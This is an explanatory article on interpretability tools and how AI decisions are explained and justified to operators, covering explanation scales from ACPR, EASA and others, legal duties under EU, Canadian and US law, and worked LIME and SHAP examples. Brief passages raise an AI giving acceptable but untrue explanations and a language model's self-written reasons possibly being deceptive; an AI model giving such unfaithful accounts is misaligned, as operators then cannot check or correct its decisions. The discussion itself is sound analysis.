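# Interpretability tools for justifying AI decisions to operators, and the levels of explanation they can give

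## What it means to justify an AI decision to an operator

Interpretability tools are methods for finding out why an AI system produced a particular output. Some build a simpler copy of the system and examine that instead. Others change an input and see how the output changes, or look at the numbers the system computes along the way. With language models, people often ask the system for its reasons. Researchers call the field explainable AI, or XAI, and much of the demand comes from work in which a person must act on individual outputs, such as a diagnosis or a parole score.

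Suppose a bank analyst reviews alerts about suspicious payments. A model has flagged a transfer from a small company's account, and she must either confirm the alert, which stops the payment, or dismiss it. She may want to know what caused the alert. The screen might show that the account is new and that the money was leaving the country on the day it came in. She also needs to know whether the alert is right, meaning that the bank has good grounds for stopping this payment. Finally, she would like to know whether she can rely on the system for future alerts, perhaps when she is too busy to check much.

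A good answer to one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. An *explanation* is an account of what led a system to produce an output. A *justification* gives reasons for accepting the output under the standards that apply to it, here the bank's rules and the law. *Assurance* is justified confidence, based on evidence, that the system will behave as intended in the conditions of its use. Developers sometimes set out that evidence in a structured argument called a safety case. Even if the explanation on the analyst's screen is accurate, the company may be an importer paying its first foreign supplier, in which case she has an explained alert with no justification. If she instead finds a court order in the file freezing the account, the alert is justified whatever caused the model to raise it. Neither finding gives her much assurance about later alerts, because the model may have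 flagged this company through a quirk of its training data that will make it wrong about the next one.

The literature does not distinguish between these words. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2018) use "justification" for any explanation of a specific decision, whether or not the decision was good. As the terms are used above, this is only an explanation.

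### Who is asking

The analyst is an *operator*, a person who uses or supervises an AI system at work and must act on, override or answer for its outputs. Other people want different explanations of the same alert. According to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), a person affected by the decision, here the company's owner, is likely to ask whether the treatment was fair and what to do differently next time, while the system's builders ask whether it works as intended and complies with equality law. An auditor cares about the whole run of decisions and the institution behind them. In *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Mittelstadt reserves the word "transparency" for the institutional side, meaning how people design, test and govern a system, as opposed to how the model works.

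Developers can use detail that would only get in an operator's way. Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates this with a car's "check engine" light. A mechanic can use the fact that the light came on because the car's software detected irregular fuel flow, while the driver needs to know that the car should go to a mechanic. Broniatowski calls only the account of the mechanism an explanation, and its meaning for the driver an interpretation. Doctors are often in the driver's position. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*, an account of a 2022 panel discussion, observes that doctors and patients often want assurance that a model is well tested and behaves reliably. A list of the model's parameters would not give them that assurance.

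The comparison with the driver is limited, though, because nobody asks the driver to defend the light. Sheh and Monteath suggest that when a service robot surprises its user, it may be better to give an explanation the user will accept than the true one, so long as it fits the behaviour the user is likely to see. Forensic and compliance work, they say, requires the real reason. The analyst may need either kind of explanation. On an ordinary day she is a user who wants the queue to move, but if the company sues, her note on the file becomes evidence. An explanation chosen because it was acceptable may then be worse than no explanation.

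### Local, global, post-hoc, faithful

A *local explanation* covers one output, such as "This transfer set off the alert because the account is new." A *global explanation* covers the system's behaviour as a whole, such as "Across all accounts, the model gives most weight to how fast money moves on." *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) shows that a true local explanation need not hold globally, using the case of Steve, whom a lender's model has refused a loan. The tool LIME fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around Steve's case, and the weights in that formula might suggest that a higher income would have got him the loan. The weights would differ for another applicant, Stacey, because each formula approximates the model only around one case, just as a straight line can follow a curve closely near one point but not everywhere.

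Steve's explanation is also *post-hoc*, meaning that a separate step produced it after the model made its decision. A short decision tree doesn't need this step because the branches that lead to the decision are the explanation.

*Fidelity*, which many papers call faithfulness, is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the output. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation seems to its reader, whether or not it has fidelity. Readers can judge plausibility for themselves, but fidelity is harder to judge. Sheh and Monteath warn that an end user may be unable to tell whether an explanation comes from the decision process or is a rationalisation that merely fits the result.

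Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, gives an example of an explanation that is plausible and false. A model scores prisoners for their risk of reoffending. It uses criminal history and age, and it never receives the prisoner's race. Both inputs correlate with race in most datasets, so an explanation that names race as the reason for a high score would fit the scores well, and a reader who has heard about biased scoring would probably believe it. But race was not an input. (Zerilli thinks the explanation would be valuable all the same if it predicted the scores, since it would be picking up a real pattern in them.)

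An explanation can also be a silly claim about the world but a correct account of the model. Zerilli describes an experiment in which Ribeiro and colleagues examined an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, because the wolf photographs in its training data generally had snow in them. "It is a wolf because there is snow" correctly explains that classifier's decision.

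### Why a neural network comes without reasons

Conventional software follows rules that somebody wrote down. If a bank's old system stops every foreign transfer from a new account, an analyst can find the rule and may be able to ask its author why it is there. Instead of writing rules for a neural network, developers set up layers of simple units and train them on many past cases with known answers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by learned numbers called weights, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function (one common choice turns every negative sum into zero). Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to bring the outputs closer to the known answers. The final weights determine what the network does with any input, but there is no record of what each weight is for.

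Even a small network is hard to interpret. Zerilli cites one that sorts offenders by risk of reoffending. It has 80 inputs and three layers of 10, 40 and 4 units. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network has 800 + 400 + 160 = 1,360 weights before the signal reaches the output, while large modern systems have billions.

Besides being large, deep networks are hard to follow because the effect of one input depends on the others. The age of an account, for example, might matter a great deal when money moves fast and hardly at all when it doesn't, and thousands of such dependencies overlap. In a linear model, each input adds its own share to the total, so a patient reader can work through even a long one piece by piece. Zerilli calls a system "fathomable" if a person can take it in all at once and "intelligible" if a person can at least inspect it in parts. Deep networks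 are neither. They are only "tractable", meaning that anyone with a computer can reproduce every calculation exactly and still not see how the system gets from the facts of a case to its conclusion. Sheh and Monteath grant that a printout of all the weights and activations (the numbers a network computes while it processes an input) would, in a sense, be a true account of the decision, but nobody could use it for anything beyond a trivial problem.

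### Does justification need explanation?

The field has formal scales for the depth of an explanation, but philosophers and lawyers disagree about how much depth matters. Zerilli holds that explanations matter mainly because they let people assess whether a decision is justified, and that a fairly shallow one is often enough. Part of the argument is that when a machine takes over a human's job, people should ask of it roughly what they asked of the human, whose brain is also opaque. A council that bans tall buildings can explain its vote without scanning its members' brains. It states what it believed and what it wanted to protect, and residents can argue with those reasons.

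A short explanation can still be wrong, so Zerilli also requires that it allow people to predict, clearly better than chance, what the system will do with other inputs. If the factors it names could not have predicted the outcome, there is little reason to think they produced it. The snow explanation passes this test, because anyone who knows that the classifier relies on snow can predict many of its mistakes. But it does not justify the classification, because snow is not part of what makes an animal a wolf. A person who knows something about wolves can therefore use the explanation to reject the classification.

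Zerilli's argument concerns supervised systems, which learn from labelled examples, and assumes their good faith on the grounds that they are too simple to have deceptive motives. That assumption may be fair for a risk score, but it would need separate evidence for a language model that writes out its own reasons.

In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) argue that explanation is necessary but not sufficient. They distinguish two problems that people often confuse. A model is inscrutable when people cannot inspect its rules, and nonintuitive when a reader can understand a rule but still not know whether it makes sense. Explanation tools address inscrutability. Readers need something else to judge whether a rule is acceptable, and in practice they use intuition, mostly without noticing.

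Sometimes an operator can judge a model's rule by intuition alone. Selbst and Barocas retell a case from Caruana and colleagues, whose pneumonia model had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death. The pattern in the records was real, because asthmatic patients monitored their breathing, went to hospital sooner, and got faster and more focused treatment there. A doctor who sees the rule knows at once that a hospital must not act on it, since doing so would take away the care that produced the good results. But machine learning is most valuable where it finds true patterns that nobody expected, and people can't judge those by intuition. For those cases Selbst and Barocas want records of how people built the model, including the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under. Zerilli concedes much of this, accepting that when existing knowledge can't account for a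 baffling correlation, even a rich explanation of the system may leave a reviewer unable to judge.

Babic and colleagues argue that people can trust an AI decision before they have an explanation of it. They draw on a distinction in the philosophy of action between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act by some standard. In their example, John gives blood because he may have caught a disease and knows the blood service will test for it. His motive explains the donation but does not justify it, because he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone at risk. In their view, post-hoc tools are meant to reveal motivating reasons but fail to do so. Justifying a decision requires normative reasons, which people can give without seeing inside the model.

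Babic and colleagues draw their supporting cases from law and medicine. An appeal judge reviews the reasons in the trial judge's opinion and does not try to work out what really moved the trial judge. Patients trust paracetamol, although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain, because it is backed by trials and regulators. Understanding also doesn't guarantee trust. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, transparent and otherwise fair algorithm for allocating donor organs that marks patients down for driving a red sports car. Understanding it perfectly would make people trust it less. They conclude that a reliable and justifiable model deserves trust even if nobody can readily understand it. To justify a patient's low place in a kidney queue, people would argue from medical need, the chance that the transplant succeeds and expected survival, perhaps with a flat ban on counting race.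 Babic and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should automate that argument. They also don't ask for a justification every time. Justifying each prediction in high-speed trading would be pointless, and in cases between that and scarce medical care, people might apply for a justification much as they lodge an appeal.

This argument is persuasive about where justifications come from, but less so about doing without explanations. People lose trust in the red-car algorithm because they can read it. In an opaque version, the penalty could go unnoticed for years unless somebody compared drivers of red cars with everyone else. Babic and colleagues accept that evidence of a bribe would matter to the appeal judge, and such evidence helps explain the trial judge's decision. They also discuss a policy of treating the sickest flu patients first, under which hospitals turn away Black patients far more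 often than White ones. They say that whether the policy can still be justified depends on what causes the disparity. White patients may be sicker overall, or the measure of sickness may miss illness in Black patients. A justification therefore seems to be enough without an explanation until someone has grounds to suspect the process, and then they will want one.

Medicine has a similar dispute, in which some writers hold that explainable systems are likely to be less accurate and that putting interpretability first may therefore be a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) reply to them in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*. An earlier version of that paper points out that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, and says designers have to take that preference into account. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* makes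 a more practical case, claiming that even approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate and help clinicians justify their decisions. Experiments with operators are needed to test that claim. Blackman reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but no equally compelling case against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

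The bank's model raises alerts, but the analyst decides whether to stop a payment, and she can ask to see the invoices first. A good track record gives her reason to take the model's alerts seriously in general, but it doesn't show whether this one is a mistake, since even a reliable model makes some. To find out, she needs evidence about the company, which she could collect without an explanation if she had the time. A faithful explanation saves her some of that time by showing which facts the alert rests on, and so which ones to check, while a plausible but false explanation leads her to check the wrong ones.

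## Scales that grade how deep an explanation goes

An explanation of the analyst's alert could range from one sentence on the model's purpose to the model's complete code and parameters, with all the data behind them. Several organisations and researchers have tried to grade this range. The scale closest to the analyst's job comes from ACPR, the French banking and insurance supervisor. Dupont, Fliche and Yang (2020) proposed it in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, after ACPR held workshops with financial firms, including one set on machine learning that raises money-laundering alerts. They define an *explanation level* as a single measure of an explanation's depth and mark four points on it.

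### ACPR's four levels

Level 1, *observation*, covers what the algorithm is for and, in outline, how it works. People can reach it without opening the code, either by watching how the output changes with the input or by reading an information sheet on the algorithm, the model and the data. For the payments model, a page would be enough if it listed the kinds of data the model uses and mentioned that the bank trained it on alerts its staff had confirmed.

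Level 2 covers why the algorithm produces a result, either in general or in one case, such as "This transfer set off the alert because the account is new." ACPR calls this *justification*, but it is only an explanation. Developers can produce it by simplifying material from the deeper levels, perhaps with a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the input would have changed the decision (for example, there would have been no alert if the account had been two years old). They can also train the model to give a reason along with each result. ACPR puts both methods at level 2, though they could differ greatly in fidelity. A simplified analysis can't be more accurate than the original, but the original was at least about the model. A trained reason is another output of the model, so someone would have to check that it matches whatever produced the alert.

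Level 3, *approximation*, again concerns how the algorithm works. The answer is often inductive, generalised from the cases someone has examined. It requires explanation tools that operate on the model itself, or a structural analysis of the algorithm, the trained model and the data. LIME, which fitted a simple formula around Steve's refused loan, seems to belong here.

Level 4, *replication*, answers the question "How to prove that the algorithm works correctly?" According to ACPR, this takes a line-by-line review of the source code, a comprehensive analysis of every dataset, and an examination of the model and its parameters.

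Two of the factors that decide which level is appropriate are who receives the explanation and what could go wrong. Dupont and colleagues work this out for systems that financial firms had already deployed. These are the main rows of their table:

| Use of AI | Who receives the explanation | What they are doing | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts for freezing assets | Compliance analyst | Analysing alerts, by an unchanged method | 1 |
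| Alerts for freezing assets | Internal control | Monitoring the process continuously | 2 |
| Alerts for freezing assets | Auditor | Inspecting it periodically | 3 |
| Proposals for insurance compensation | Customer | Going through the compensation process | 1 |
| Pre-filled insurance quotes | Customer | Requesting a quote online | 2 |
| Pre-filled insurance quotes | Internal control or internal auditor | Checking compliance | 3 |
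| Calculation of solvency margins | Validation team | Validating the model and its updates | 4 |
| Calculation of solvency margins | Management and supervisory bodies | Approving the model | 2 |

The two insurance customers get different levels because of the law. An insurer must tell people why it is offering them one product and not another, so a customer asking for a quote needs a reason. For the customer with a claim, ACPR lists only a risk to customer satisfaction. In the solvency rows, the levels differ because the recipients have different jobs. The validation team and the board deal with the same model and much the same risks, but the validators have to examine how the model works, while the board only has to approve it.

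The compliance analyst gets the least detailed explanation, even though she has to act on every alert. ACPR reasons that she investigates each alert just as she did when simple rules raised them, so the model adds no risk at this step. An auditor has the harder job of comparing the model's efficiency with that of people, in a process where the law requires the bank to achieve a result, not just make a reasonable effort.

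The reasoning is sound as long as her method really is unchanged, which is ACPR's condition for this row, but that condition can easily fail. If the bank doubles her caseload because the model is supposed to save time, she can no longer check everything she used to, even if the manual hasn't changed. Dupont and colleagues also warn that people may feel they take on more responsibility by contradicting an algorithm than by confirming it. An analyst who feels this way has changed her method, and would need at least level 2, because a general description of the model doesn't show which facts this alert rests on.

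### What the single number hides

ACPR's levels grade explanations, not models, so it makes no sense for a supplier to advertise a "level-3 model". The same decision tree can have a level-4 explanation that details every branch and a level-1 explanation that only identifies it as a decision tree and lists its inputs. The level-1 explanation is enough where people don't need to know the details or where the firm must not disclose them, as could happen with a model used to find criminals.

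A high level doesn't guarantee that anybody understands much, either. A bank that owns a neural network has its code, data and weights, and its staff could go through all of them, as level 4 requires. The network would still be only tractable, in Zerilli's sense, and the staff might understand no better why it flagged a particular payment.

Dupont and colleagues admit in a footnote that the scale is by definition an over-simplification. It is meant to help firms choose a target, and they still expect people to analyse explanations along several dimensions. They say an ideal explanation would be accurate, comprehensive, comprehensible, concise, actionable, robust and reusable, but they doubt that any explanation can have all seven properties at once. An auditor would presumably give up concision for accuracy. An analyst may care most that the explanation is actionable, which for ACPR includes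 helping a person override the output. The levels don't measure any of these properties, so a badly fitted approximation of the model's behaviour is at level 3, while an accurate list of its inputs is at level 1.

Levels 1 to 3 concern what the algorithm does and why. Level 4, the top of the scale, requires proof that the algorithm works correctly, which is no longer a question about one decision. A complete level-4 review would be evidence towards assurance, but it wouldn't tell the analyst whether to stop the importer's payment.

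The levels ACPR suggested are a supervisor's proposals, not rules. ACPR based them on what it called an initial market analysis and offered the scale for public consultation.

### Scales that grade something else

In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) starts from how much authority the machine has. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information, with the right detail and at the right time, on how an application produces its results. The paper divides explainability by audience. *Development explainability* is for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators, who want to examine the system in depth. *Operational explainability* is for end users, such as pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers.

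In EASA's scheme, how much operational explainability end users need depends on the system's AI level. At level 1A the system only helps a person perceive things, as with a display that highlights nearby aircraft, and EASA requires nothing beyond its existing rules for interfaces. At 1B a system might suggest which airport to divert to, so the pilot needs enough explanation to use the suggestion in a decision. Levels 2A and 2B cover systems that can select and carry out actions while a person oversees them, and by 2B the explanation has to support something like a discussion between colleagues. At 3A the person steps in only when needed and must have enough information to override the system. At 3B there is no end user, so operational explainability doesn't apply, but EASA expects development explainability at every level.

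Neither EASA nor ACPR asks for much new explanation when the AI leaves a person's work unchanged. Both expect the need for explanation to change with the work, but EASA covers the operator's side in far more detail. Its ten numbered objectives for operational explainability require an applicant (the company seeking approval) to present explanations clearly, choose a level of abstraction that suits the task and the user's expertise, decide when explanations appear, and let users ask for more. For example, a system that can lower the undercarriage should tell the crew before it does so, because the aircraft will then fly differently. In an emergency, there may be no benefit in explaining anything until later. EASA also counts what users learn in training as "latent" explainability, since a pilot who knows how a system generally behaves can often work out why it did something without being told.

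Objective EXP-12 comes close to requiring material for a justification. Under it, an explanation is relevant only if the person can use it to assess whether the decision or action is appropriate. Such an explanation might include the goal of the action, the weight each factor had, the sources of the data, or a trade-off between cost and risk. This goes beyond stating a cause, because a pilot who knows the system chose a route to save fuel can decide that fuel is not the priority today.

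Objective EXP-17 requires the applicant to ensure that each explanation is valid. It is the requirement closest to fidelity, but EASA doesn't explain how an applicant might comply with it, as it does for most of the other operational objectives.

EASA released a proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August. According to its notice (EASA, 2026), the issue adds guidance on reinforcement learning, symbolic AI, and level-3 systems, where the human may be remote or absent. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters, reports that the issue keeps the split between operational and development explainability and adds two forms of oversight for level 3. In one, a remote person intervenes when the system raises an alert, and in the other, a separate automated system replaces the human monitor. In early September, EASA (2026) still called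 the issue proposed in a paper it presented to a conference of aviation authorities in Kuala Lumpur.

In 2014, Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a scale for people who supervise robots and other software agents. Their *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency* (SAT) model builds on Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is going on, comprehends it, and projects what will happen next. The model sorts the information on an operator's screen into three corresponding levels. If a soldier is supervising a driverless supply truck, level 1 shows the truck's state, goal and current action, such as heading for the depot by the northern road. Level 2 adds the reasoning, for example that a bridge on the southern road is blocked. Level 3 adds the expected outcome and its uncertainty, perhaps an arrival in forty minutes with some chance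 of running short of fuel.

Most accounts of a single AI decision describe what caused it. SAT's third level covers what to expect, which is often what someone deciding whether to intervene needs most. For the payments analyst, it would include how often alerts like this one turn out to be correct. She would probably want to see that figure, even though it doesn't explain the alert.

*Levels of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human-Aligned Conversational Explanations* (Dazeley, Vamplew and colleagues, 2021) sorts explanations by what they refer to, using the example of a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian. The lowest-level explanations describe the car's reaction to its input, for instance that it did not recognise a person pushing a bicycle. Higher-level explanations refer to the car's own aims (it was keeping to the right lane for an exit), its model of other people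 (it computed that the pedestrian was giving way), and shared expectations (it had the right of way and people would expect it to drive on). A further kind describes how the system generated the explanation itself, so that investigators can check that the system isn't hiding the true reasons.

Dazeley and colleagues argue that people need these broader explanations before they will accept and trust AI decisions. They offer the list to show the range of possible answers, not as a finding about the accident. According to the preliminary findings they cite, the car had detected the pedestrian six seconds before impact. With 1.3 seconds left, the software determined that it needed to brake hard, but emergency braking was not enabled. Any of the explanations about aims and expectations would have sounded reasonable, but investigators needed to know about this setting.

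The newest of these scales, which grades the system, comes from *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, 2026). The paper reviews 105 studies and proposes six levels, modelled on the levels of autonomy for vehicles. At level 0, there is no explanation. At level 1, people can access an explanation while the system runs. At level 2, the system detects by itself that some behaviour needs explaining and provides the explanation. Level 3 adds versions for different audiences, and level 4 adds explanations that adapt to a person's needs and follow-up questions. At level 5, the system could explain everything it has done, will do or would do in a hypothetical case, to anyone relevant.

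No working system in the review got past level 2, and only concepts received higher grades. A system that explains itself only on request can reach level 1 at most, however good its answers. Beyer and colleagues also found no accepted standard for evaluating explanations, so a high grade would mean that a system can explain more, to more people, but not that its explanations are good.

| Scale | What it measures | Bottom | Top |
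|---|---|---|---|
| ACPR | Depth of an explanation | What the algorithm is for | Proof that the algorithm works correctly |
| EASA's AI levels | Authority of the system, from which the end user's need for explanation follows | AI sharpens what a person perceives | AI acts with no end user |
| Chen and colleagues | What an operator can learn about an agent's situation | Its state, goal and action | Expected outcome and uncertainty |
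| Dazeley and colleagues | What an explanation refers to | Reaction to an input | How the system generated the explanation |
| Beyer and colleagues | A system's ability to explain itself | No explanation | All behaviour, for every relevant audience |

The same explanation can therefore get different grades on different scales. "This transfer set off the alert because the account is new" is at level 2 for ACPR. It is also at level 2 for Chen and colleagues, because it gives a reason but no forecast. Dazeley and colleagues would put it at the lowest level. For Beyer and colleagues, the grade would depend partly on whether the analyst had to click to see it. Its grade on each scale would be the same even if it were false.

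The four principles published by NIST, the US standards institute, do include fidelity, but they are conditions to meet, not grades. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Phillips and colleagues say that a system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes, that its intended users should be able to understand them, and that they should correctly reflect why the system produced the output. They call this last condition explanation accuracy and distinguish it from the accuracy of the decision, since a system can correctly explain how it reached a wrong answer. The fourth principle, knowledge limits, is that a system should operate only in the conditions it was designed for and only when it is confident enough in its output. EASA has similar objectives that systems monitor whether their inputs are within the range they were designed for and that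 users learn what to do when they are not. For the analyst, a note that the model has had little data on companies of this kind might be more useful than another reason for the alert.

### What the law owes operators

NIST's principles are voluntary, and EASA describes its concept paper as preparation for rules that don't exist yet. The most general legal duties towards operators are in Articles 13 and 14 of the EU's AI Act, which apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk.

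Article 13 requires providers to make such a system transparent enough for its deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its limits and any features that help explain its output. Article 14 requires the system's design to let the people who oversee it understand what it can and cannot do, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output when they decide to.

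These articles don't specify a level of explanation or require that an operator receive a reason for every output. A provider might comply by supplying good documentation and training, which ACPR would put at level 1. But the requirement to "interpret the output correctly" would be hard to meet at level 1 if the operator had to judge individual cases based on the output. The articles set requirements for how the provider designs the system, and they give the operator no personal right to an explanation.

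Neither article applies yet, because the EU postponed both in a 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus. Etemad (2026) notes in *SCITUS*, a preprint that presents a framework for complying with AI rules in Canada, that the high-risk duties now start in December 2027. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the start date as 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's own list, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules.

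Even then, Articles 13 and 14 may not help the payments analyst. The Act's list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but that entry explicitly excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, and no entry covers a bank's money-laundering alerts. The articles would probably protect a loan officer at her bank but not her. The bank might still give her explanations because a supervisor such as ACPR expects them.

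Pilots and controllers will get their version of Articles 13 and 14 through aviation law. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in response to the section of the Act that contains those articles. Because the proposal concerns binding rules, it may eventually matter more to operators than the concept paper.

### What the law owes people affected by a decision

Most other legal duties to explain are owed to the person affected by the decision. The clearest example is Article 86 of the AI Act, which lets that person obtain from the deployer a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. It applies when the deployer bases a decision on the output of a system on the high-risk list, other than one for critical infrastructure, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person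 considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The explanation has to cover the deployer's decision as well as the model's output. If a loan officer overrules a favourable score because the applicant's documents look forged, the suspected forgery is a main element of the decision. If she follows the score, the bank has to explain a decision whose reasons it may not know, and it will depend on what the provider supplied under Article 13. A duty to the applicant can therefore create a practical need to give operators explanations.

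The start date of Article 86 is less clear than those of the other two. The Omnibus postponed the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but Article 86 is in a later chapter whose original date was 2 August 2026, so on a literal reading it already applies. However, it depends on the classification of high-risk systems in the postponed chapter, so people may have difficulty using it before December 2027.

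Europeans also have an older, separate right under Article 15 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. A person subject to a fully automated decision with significant effects can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice explained what that means in case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract for ten euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, and she wanted to know how the check had worked.

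The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard, because she couldn't understand them. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If the company thinks an answer would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

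On ACPR's scale, the Court rejected something like level-4 material and suggested a counterfactual explanation, which belongs at level 2. For the person affected, a deeper explanation can therefore be less lawful than a shallower one. The words "actually applied" also seem to rule out an explanation that is easy to understand but untrue. The judgment doesn't prescribe how a company should check that its explanation is true.

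Canada grades its duties by the harm a decision could do. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal institutions, which according to Etemad run more than 300 such systems, and it sorts systems into impact levels I to IV. In the Directive's original 2019 text, a department with a level I system could explain its common results in general terms, for example on an FAQ page. At level II it had to explain a refusal to anyone who asked. At levels III and IV it had to include the explanation with the refusal, and a person had to make the final decision. Higher levels thus made people more certain to receive an explanation of their own case, but hardly changed how deep it went in ACPR's sense. The government has since amended the Directive, and systems that predate 24 June 2025 had until 24 June 2026 to comply with the new version. The duty to explain serves the applicant, but the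 people who make the final decisions at levels III and IV are operators, and they will need explanations of their own.

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before anyone used neural networks to make those decisions. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses an application to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant did not reach the qualifying score is not specific enough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in circulars of 2022 and 2023 that using a complicated model does not excuse a lender from this duty. The Bureau has since withdrawn much of its guidance, but the duty still applies to lenders that use such models because it rests on the statute and the regulation.

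The reasons a lender gives can be as short as "length of residence." The official commentary on Regulation B says they must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, but need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

For scoring systems, the commentary describes ways to find the principal reasons. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average, either of people who only just passed or of all applicants. Suppose an applicant gets 12 points for length of residence, 20 for existing debts and 35 for income. If people who just passed averaged 30, 45 and 38, the shortfalls are 18, 25 and 3, and a lender that reports two reasons will name debts and residence. If all applicants averaged 40, 42 and 65, the shortfalls are 28, 22 and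 30, so the reasons become income and residence. Both lists are accurate, but they would give the applicant different ideas about what to fix.

This arithmetic works because a traditional scorecard gives each factor its own points. A neural network's inputs interact, so it has no separate points to compare. The lender has to choose another method of dividing the score among the inputs before it can name a principal reason, and the reason given in the applicant's letter will depend on that choice.

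## Explanations computed from inputs and outputs

The best-known methods for explaining a complex model's output are LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations. They all compare the model's outputs for different inputs, so nobody needs to know what the model's weights mean.

A very small model is enough to show how the methods differ. Suppose the analyst's alert model uses two yes-or-no facts about a payment. A is 1 if the customer has never paid this payee before, and B is 1 if the amount is unusually large for this customer. The score is

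f = 0.1 + 0.2A + 0.1B + 0.4AB

and the system raises an alert at 0.5 or above. Only four kinds of payment are possible:

| Payee | Amount | Score | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Ordinary | 0.1 | No |
| New | Ordinary | 0.3 | No |
| Known | Large | 0.2 | No |
| New | Large | 0.8 | Yes |

The analyst's payment is of the last kind, and half of its score comes from the AB term, which counts only when both facts are true. If she had this table, she would know how the model scores every possible payment. But a table for a model with thirty yes-or-no facts would have over a billion rows, so an explanation has to leave out nearly all of them.

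### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, the method behind the explanation of Steve's refused loan. The tool describes the case as a list of components that a person would recognise, such as the words in an email or the patches of an image. It makes many altered copies of the case by removing components at random, and runs the model on each copy. Then it fits a linear formula g to the resulting scores, giving more weight to copies that are close to the original. The best formula is the one with the smallest weighted error,

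Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where π(z) = exp(−D(z)² / σ²).

Here D(z) is the distance between copy z and the original, and the width σ determines how fast the weights fall with distance. A limit K on the number of components keeps the formula short.

For the alert, removing a component means setting A or B to 0. Suppose the tool makes the four possible copies equally often and uses a width that gives the original a weight of 1, a copy with one change 0.5, and the copy with both changes 0.25. The best-fitting formula is about g = −0.08 + 0.47A + 0.37B. The bank could truthfully tell the analyst that, in a simple formula that roughly matches the model near this payment, the new payee counts for 0.47 and the large amount for 0.37.

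The linear formula is only a rough match because it has no AB term. It gives the alert a score of 0.76 when the true score is 0.8, and gives a payment with neither fact a score below zero. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the tool can estimate this error from its own copies and show it to the user.

The weights also depend on the settings. They are 0.4 for the payee and 0.3 for the amount if the width is so large that all four copies count equally, and they approach 0.6 and 0.5 if the width is very small. If the bank sets K to 1 to save space on the screen, the analyst sees only the new payee, though the amount was just as necessary for the alert. With many inputs, the tool can try only a sample of the possible copies, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a further source of uncertainty.

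### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which applies the Shapley value by treating a model's inputs as the players and its score as the payoff. SHAP produces an *attribution*, a set of numbers that divides an output among the inputs said to have caused it. To calculate one, the bank needs a baseline, a reference case to compare the payment with.

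Take an ordinary payment to a known payee as the baseline (A = B = 0), with its score of 0.1, and switch the two facts on one at a time. If the new payee comes first, it raises the score to 0.3 and the amount then raises it to 0.8, so the payee gets 0.2 and the amount 0.5. If the amount comes first, it gets 0.1 and the payee gets 0.6. The Shapley values are the averages over both orders, 0.4 for the payee and 0.3 for the amount. For input i in a model with n inputs, the formula is

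φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The sum covers every set S of inputs other than i, and v(S) is the score with only the inputs in S switched on. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

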